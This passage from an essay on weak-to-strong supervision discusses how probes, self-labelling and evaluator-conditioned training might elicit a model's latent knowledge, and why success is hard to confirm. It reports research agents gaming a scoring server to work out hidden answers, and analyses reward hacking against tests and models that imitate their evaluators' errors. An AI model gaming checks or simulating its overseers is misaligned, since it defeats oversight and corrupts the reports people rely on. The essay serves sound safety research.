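| Overlap density | 0.75 | Which examples have similar activations | Keeps the half that best fits the student's activations |
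| Curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing beyond ordinary training | Starts with the most confident labels |
| Loss drop | 0.62 | How much its loss on each example falls | Softens labels that the student finds hard to learn |

The highest-scoring of these uses CCS probes to look for a true–false direction in the student's activations. The weak labels determine which end of the direction means "true", and the student trains briefly on examples weighted by agreement. The last stage uses no labels. It makes small random changes to the student's added weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and keep them consistent when the two chat responses swap places.

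The two methods that rely most on the student's own judgement scored highest, as the elicitation hypothesis would predict. But the curriculum method, which used only the labels and their confidence, still scored 0.68, far above the 0.23 that two researchers reached with earlier methods. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so some of each score may come from picking lucky runs.

Anthropic reports how well two of the methods transferred to checking mathematics and code. The agents' best method overall, which had reached 0.97 on chat preferences, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's zero-shot predictions were poor. Elicitation could plausibly explain that pattern, since a method that amplifies the student's judgement should fail where that judgement is bad.

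The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the noise model. The best method may therefore still be untested at that scale.

### Whether the model has the right concept

In the same experiment, from April 2026, AI systems outperformed specialists, though only two specialists and on one problem. The researchers could still follow what the agents had done, and they say checking the agents' ideas took much less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward such agents only for results.

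How a model acquires an ability may affect whether it can also judge its own work. Human text contains many code reviews, bug reports and complaints from users, so a model that learns programming from it probably also learns what people count as a good program. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman abilities might instead come from reinforcement learning, without human examples for the model to learn from.

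Suppose a company rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model needs to represent what makes programs pass. But a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs earns the same reward as one that does what the user wanted. The reward doesn't require the model to tell the two programs apart, so it could become extraordinarily good at programming without getting better at judging whether code does what the user asked.

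One reply is that developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on a great deal of human text, so the models should already have the concept of following a request. If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the base model can do, the resulting abilities should also stay fairly close to that text. This reply gets weaker as reinforcement learning takes models further from anything people have written. A model may understand well what it means for an ordinary program to follow instructions but be unable to apply that understanding to a kind of program that no person has seen.

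The other reply extends the argument about the diamond in the vault, where predicting the faked footage required encoding the tampering. Similarly, a model that reliably satisfies users on hard tasks must keep track of what satisfies them. This is a good argument that the model encodes whatever its training depended on, but it gives no assurance that the model encodes the difference between a program that works and one that only appears to work, if both earned the same reward.

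A model could also have all the relevant information but organize it differently from people. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI represents what is at every point in space. The AI has no single feature for "in the vault", but it could compute the answer by searching every point for a diamond. It would have to learn that calculation from the labels. This would be easy for the diamond but might be very hard for a concept like "safe to run".

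In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set this problem aside by assuming that the AI and its developers share the same variables. They ask what it would even mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its model of the world.

Researchers could test whether judgement comes with ability by training a model on a reward that sometimes differs from what people want. They would then compare the accuracy of probes before and after training, using only cases where a program passes the tests but ignores the request. If the model became much better at writing code but the probes became no more accurate, it would have gained ability without gaining the concept needed to supervise it.

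### The human simulator

Even if a model represents the truth, training on human labels may pick out something else. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the vault's AI. It reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on videos they can judge with confidence. Two very different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly:

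- **Direct translator:** It finds what the AI has encoded about the diamond and reports that.
- **Human simulator:** It works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a thief fools the camera so well that no person could notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel even a few of the training videos, the human simulator also fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

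A language model could easily become a human simulator, since pretraining on human text teaches it to predict what people will say. Burns and colleagues call the resulting problem imitation saliency. Future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, including human mistakes. The student models in their experiments were not pretrained to predict a small language model's answers, so they had no comparable pressure to learn its mistakes.

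Experiments in which small models stand in for people may understate how much superhuman models would copy their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, but the trend could reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are usually better at predicting people. Students already failed almost completely when the prompt revealed the supervisor's opinion. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy between small models and people by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

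Friedl and colleagues turn the worry into two theorems. The first is that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" AI will simulate the evaluator. This follows almost directly from their definition of a robustly capable AI as one that gets the highest possible reward in every situation. The evaluator gives the reward, so an AI that told the truth where the evaluator was wrong would lose reward.

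Real students don't meet that definition. They train on limited data, often stop early, and regularly disagree with their supervisors. The theorem describes the result of perfect optimization, which matches Burns and colleagues' view that naive training on unlimited data should end with the student imitating its supervisor.

The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or broken. An AI trained on those labels might learn to recognize broken code, or it might learn to predict the engineer's verdict. Both would give the same correct answers until the AI was shown a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see. A training method that doesn't favor one over the other could produce either, so it can't guarantee honesty.

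But the theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect the model's internals, or that favour one of two equally successful solutions. The premise about salience is a claim that ordinary training does favour the truth.

Some evidence supports that claim. A model that reported popular opinion should do badly on TruthfulQA, but Llama 70B did well after training on its own labels, though the leak in the answer groups probably inflated its score. But human text contains many corrections to common misconceptions, so a model could do well by predicting what an informed person would say. That won't help with questions that no informed person can answer.

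### Attempts to avoid the simulator

One suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward a reporter if its answers vary with the AI's internal state. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, so most of that state doesn't affect them. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing anything about the diamond.

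Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try telling the model how good its evaluator is. They accept that students correct some of a supervisor's errors, but expect them to learn the systematic ones. Each training prompt therefore describes the evaluator's weaknesses, and after training the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model learns how the feedback depends on the evaluator and can work out what a better one would approve of.

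In one test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned *s*, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that stood for how much the evaluator liked agreement. The model saw a description of *s* in training, and the researchers tested it with *s* described as zero, a value it had never seen:

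| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine six training runs in which the model learned to use the descriptions with three in which it stayed as sycophantic as before. In another test, the researchers trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels, though the figure was 82.0% before any slanted training.

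The experiments are small, as Harris and colleagues say, and a seven-billion-parameter model surely has the concept of a correct one-digit sum. The method also depends on people knowing their own weaknesses well enough to describe them. The phrase "an ideal evaluator" might lead a model to simulate what people imagine such an evaluator would say.

Probes use a model's internal activations rather than its stated answers, but they need labels too. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's false labels did not recover the true answers on Alice's prompts. Examining a model's internals helps only if something other than the flawed labels shows where to look.

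### Whether flawed labels are enough

A simplified calculation shows how the truth could win or lose. Suppose a model chooses between concepts according to how salient they are at the start and how well they fit the labels. It begins with 1,024 equally salient concepts, one of which is the truth. It also has a human simulator, which is 1,024 times less salient but predicts 97% of the human labels. The other concepts are unrelated to the labels. These are roughly the numbers of labels the truth needs to stand out from the unrelated concepts, and the human simulator needs to overtake the truth:

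| Accuracy of human labels | Truth stands out after | Simulator overtakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 labels | 36 labels |
| 75% | 53 labels | 16 labels |
| 60% | 345 labels | 13 labels |

With labels that are 90% accurate, the model could learn the truth if training stopped somewhere between 19 and 36 labels. With labels that are 75% accurate, the simulator moves ahead before the truth has emerged, and more labels only increase its lead.

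The result depends heavily on how predictable the human mistakes are. If the simulator could predict only 80% of the labels in the middle row, it would need about 112 labels to overtake the truth, which would again leave time to stop. Real training doesn't weigh concepts this neatly, but the calculation shows that labels with many random errors may be less dangerous than labels with fewer errors that the model can easily predict.

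The closest published test with people comes from Wen and colleagues' work on self-labelling. A pretrained model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be by the man. Five annotators tried the same task. They were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, and on 53.8% of 48 pairs that the researchers then used as examples in the model's prompt. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning on labels from other sources:

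| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.5% |
| The model's own labels (ICM) | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% |

Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability, but this was hardly a fair test. If the annotators' mistakes were random, 48 labels with 53.8% accuracy contain only about 0.2 bits of information about the correct answers, too little to choose reliably between even two concepts. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on thousands of human labels for the same task.

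The experiment shows that the model had an ability these people lacked and that a method with no human labels could elicit it, but not that flawed human labels could. With only 100 test pairs, the annotators' 60% score could be off by about ten points either way.

This experiment is closer to real oversight than most weak-to-strong experiments in one respect, because the weak supervisors were people and the model was clearly better than they were. Other conditions were much easier than in real oversight. The prompt named the concept, every pair had exactly one right answer, and the model very likely learned the ability from human text. Wen and colleagues also can't rule out that the blog posts were in the pretraining data. There was also little risk of the model becoming a human simulator, since people who do little better than guess have few consistent beliefs for it to imitate.

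### If supervisors only elicit

If weak-to-strong gains come only from elicitation, labels can't add knowledge or values that the model lacks. For example, a doctor who has noticed an undocumented side effect couldn't teach the model about it by labelling answers.

This limit differs from the failure on poems about the sun, where the model lacked only an indication of what people preferred. Labels could have provided that even if they can only elicit. So under this reading, supervisors can choose among the values a model already represents, including unusual ones, but can't add new ones.

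If weak supervision works by elicitation, methods without labels are direct alternatives to it. Wen and colleagues describe self-labelling as a special case of the weak-to-strong problem in which researchers ignore the weak human labels. They present it as a way to bring out a model's skills without being limited by human ability. In their proposal, people would still write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. The model would judge which of two responses follows a principle better, and training would reward responses like the better one.

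Human labels still have one advantage, which is that they are evidence against concepts unrelated to what people want. It might be sensible to use label-free methods to find a few candidate concepts, then a small number of careful labels to choose between them. Choosing one of eight takes 3 bits, or about six labels that are each 90% accurate. But if one of the eight is a human simulator, those labels won't reliably separate it from the truth. People would need to find cases where the two disagree and somehow establish the right answer.

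### If supervisors also teach

If students learn from their supervisors, who labels the data matters much more. The doctor's observation could reach the model through her labels, and a panel of specialists with different experience could teach it more than one specialist. It would then be a mistake to drop human labels just because a self-labelling method has a similar average score, since the questions that only people can answer might be few but still the important ones.

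The student can also learn the supervisors' mistakes this way. If the whole panel shared a blind spot, its labels would be consistently wrong in the same way, and collecting more of them would reinforce the error. AI assistants might not add much independent knowledge to the panel either, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar errors.

The best way to spend a labeling budget depends on whether weak labels only elicit what the strong model already knows or also teach it something new. If they only elicit, a few clear examples may be enough, and a large set of flawed ones mostly trains the model to imitate its supervisor. If they also teach, a large and varied set is worth paying for, provided that its errors are random or somebody can find the systematic ones.

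### Why success would be hard to confirm

Every measure of success so far, including PGR, has relied on correct answers. The agents' search did too, because the server could score a submission only by comparing it with those answers. Some agents used the scores to work out the answers, by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether PGR rose. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and caught them partly because they could tell what a legitimate solution looked like.

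In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. This extends automated research beyond weak supervision, but it still requires an existing benchmark.

On a task that nobody can check, a student that disagrees with its supervisor might be correcting a mistake or making one. Burns and colleagues list signs of successful elicitation that researchers could look for without labels. The student should be able to disagree with its supervisor, its answers should be consistent, and bringing out the intended concept shouldn't require large changes to the model. But a student that has settled on the wrong concept can also meet all of these conditions. For example, a student that simulates a person's answers can be consistent if that person is consistent.

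The student's confidence is no better as a guide. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in models' scores on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions came from the mathematics. A figure of 50% would mean that the models were about as decisive on the opinions as on the mathematics. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some separated right from wrong solutions well. A model's confidence therefore didn't show that a question had a correct answer.

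Canavan and colleagues call the resulting danger silent failure. Their example is a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it had learned to flag only what people would notice, it would report that nothing was wrong, and nobody would have a reason to look again.

Researchers can test supervision methods on tasks where the truth is available but hidden from the supervisor. In sandwiching, which Mallen and colleagues describe, non-experts supervise a model and experts then check the results. A method that fails this test is clearly not ready. Even if it passes, using it on tasks that experts can't check means assuming that the same concept will still guide the model's answers.
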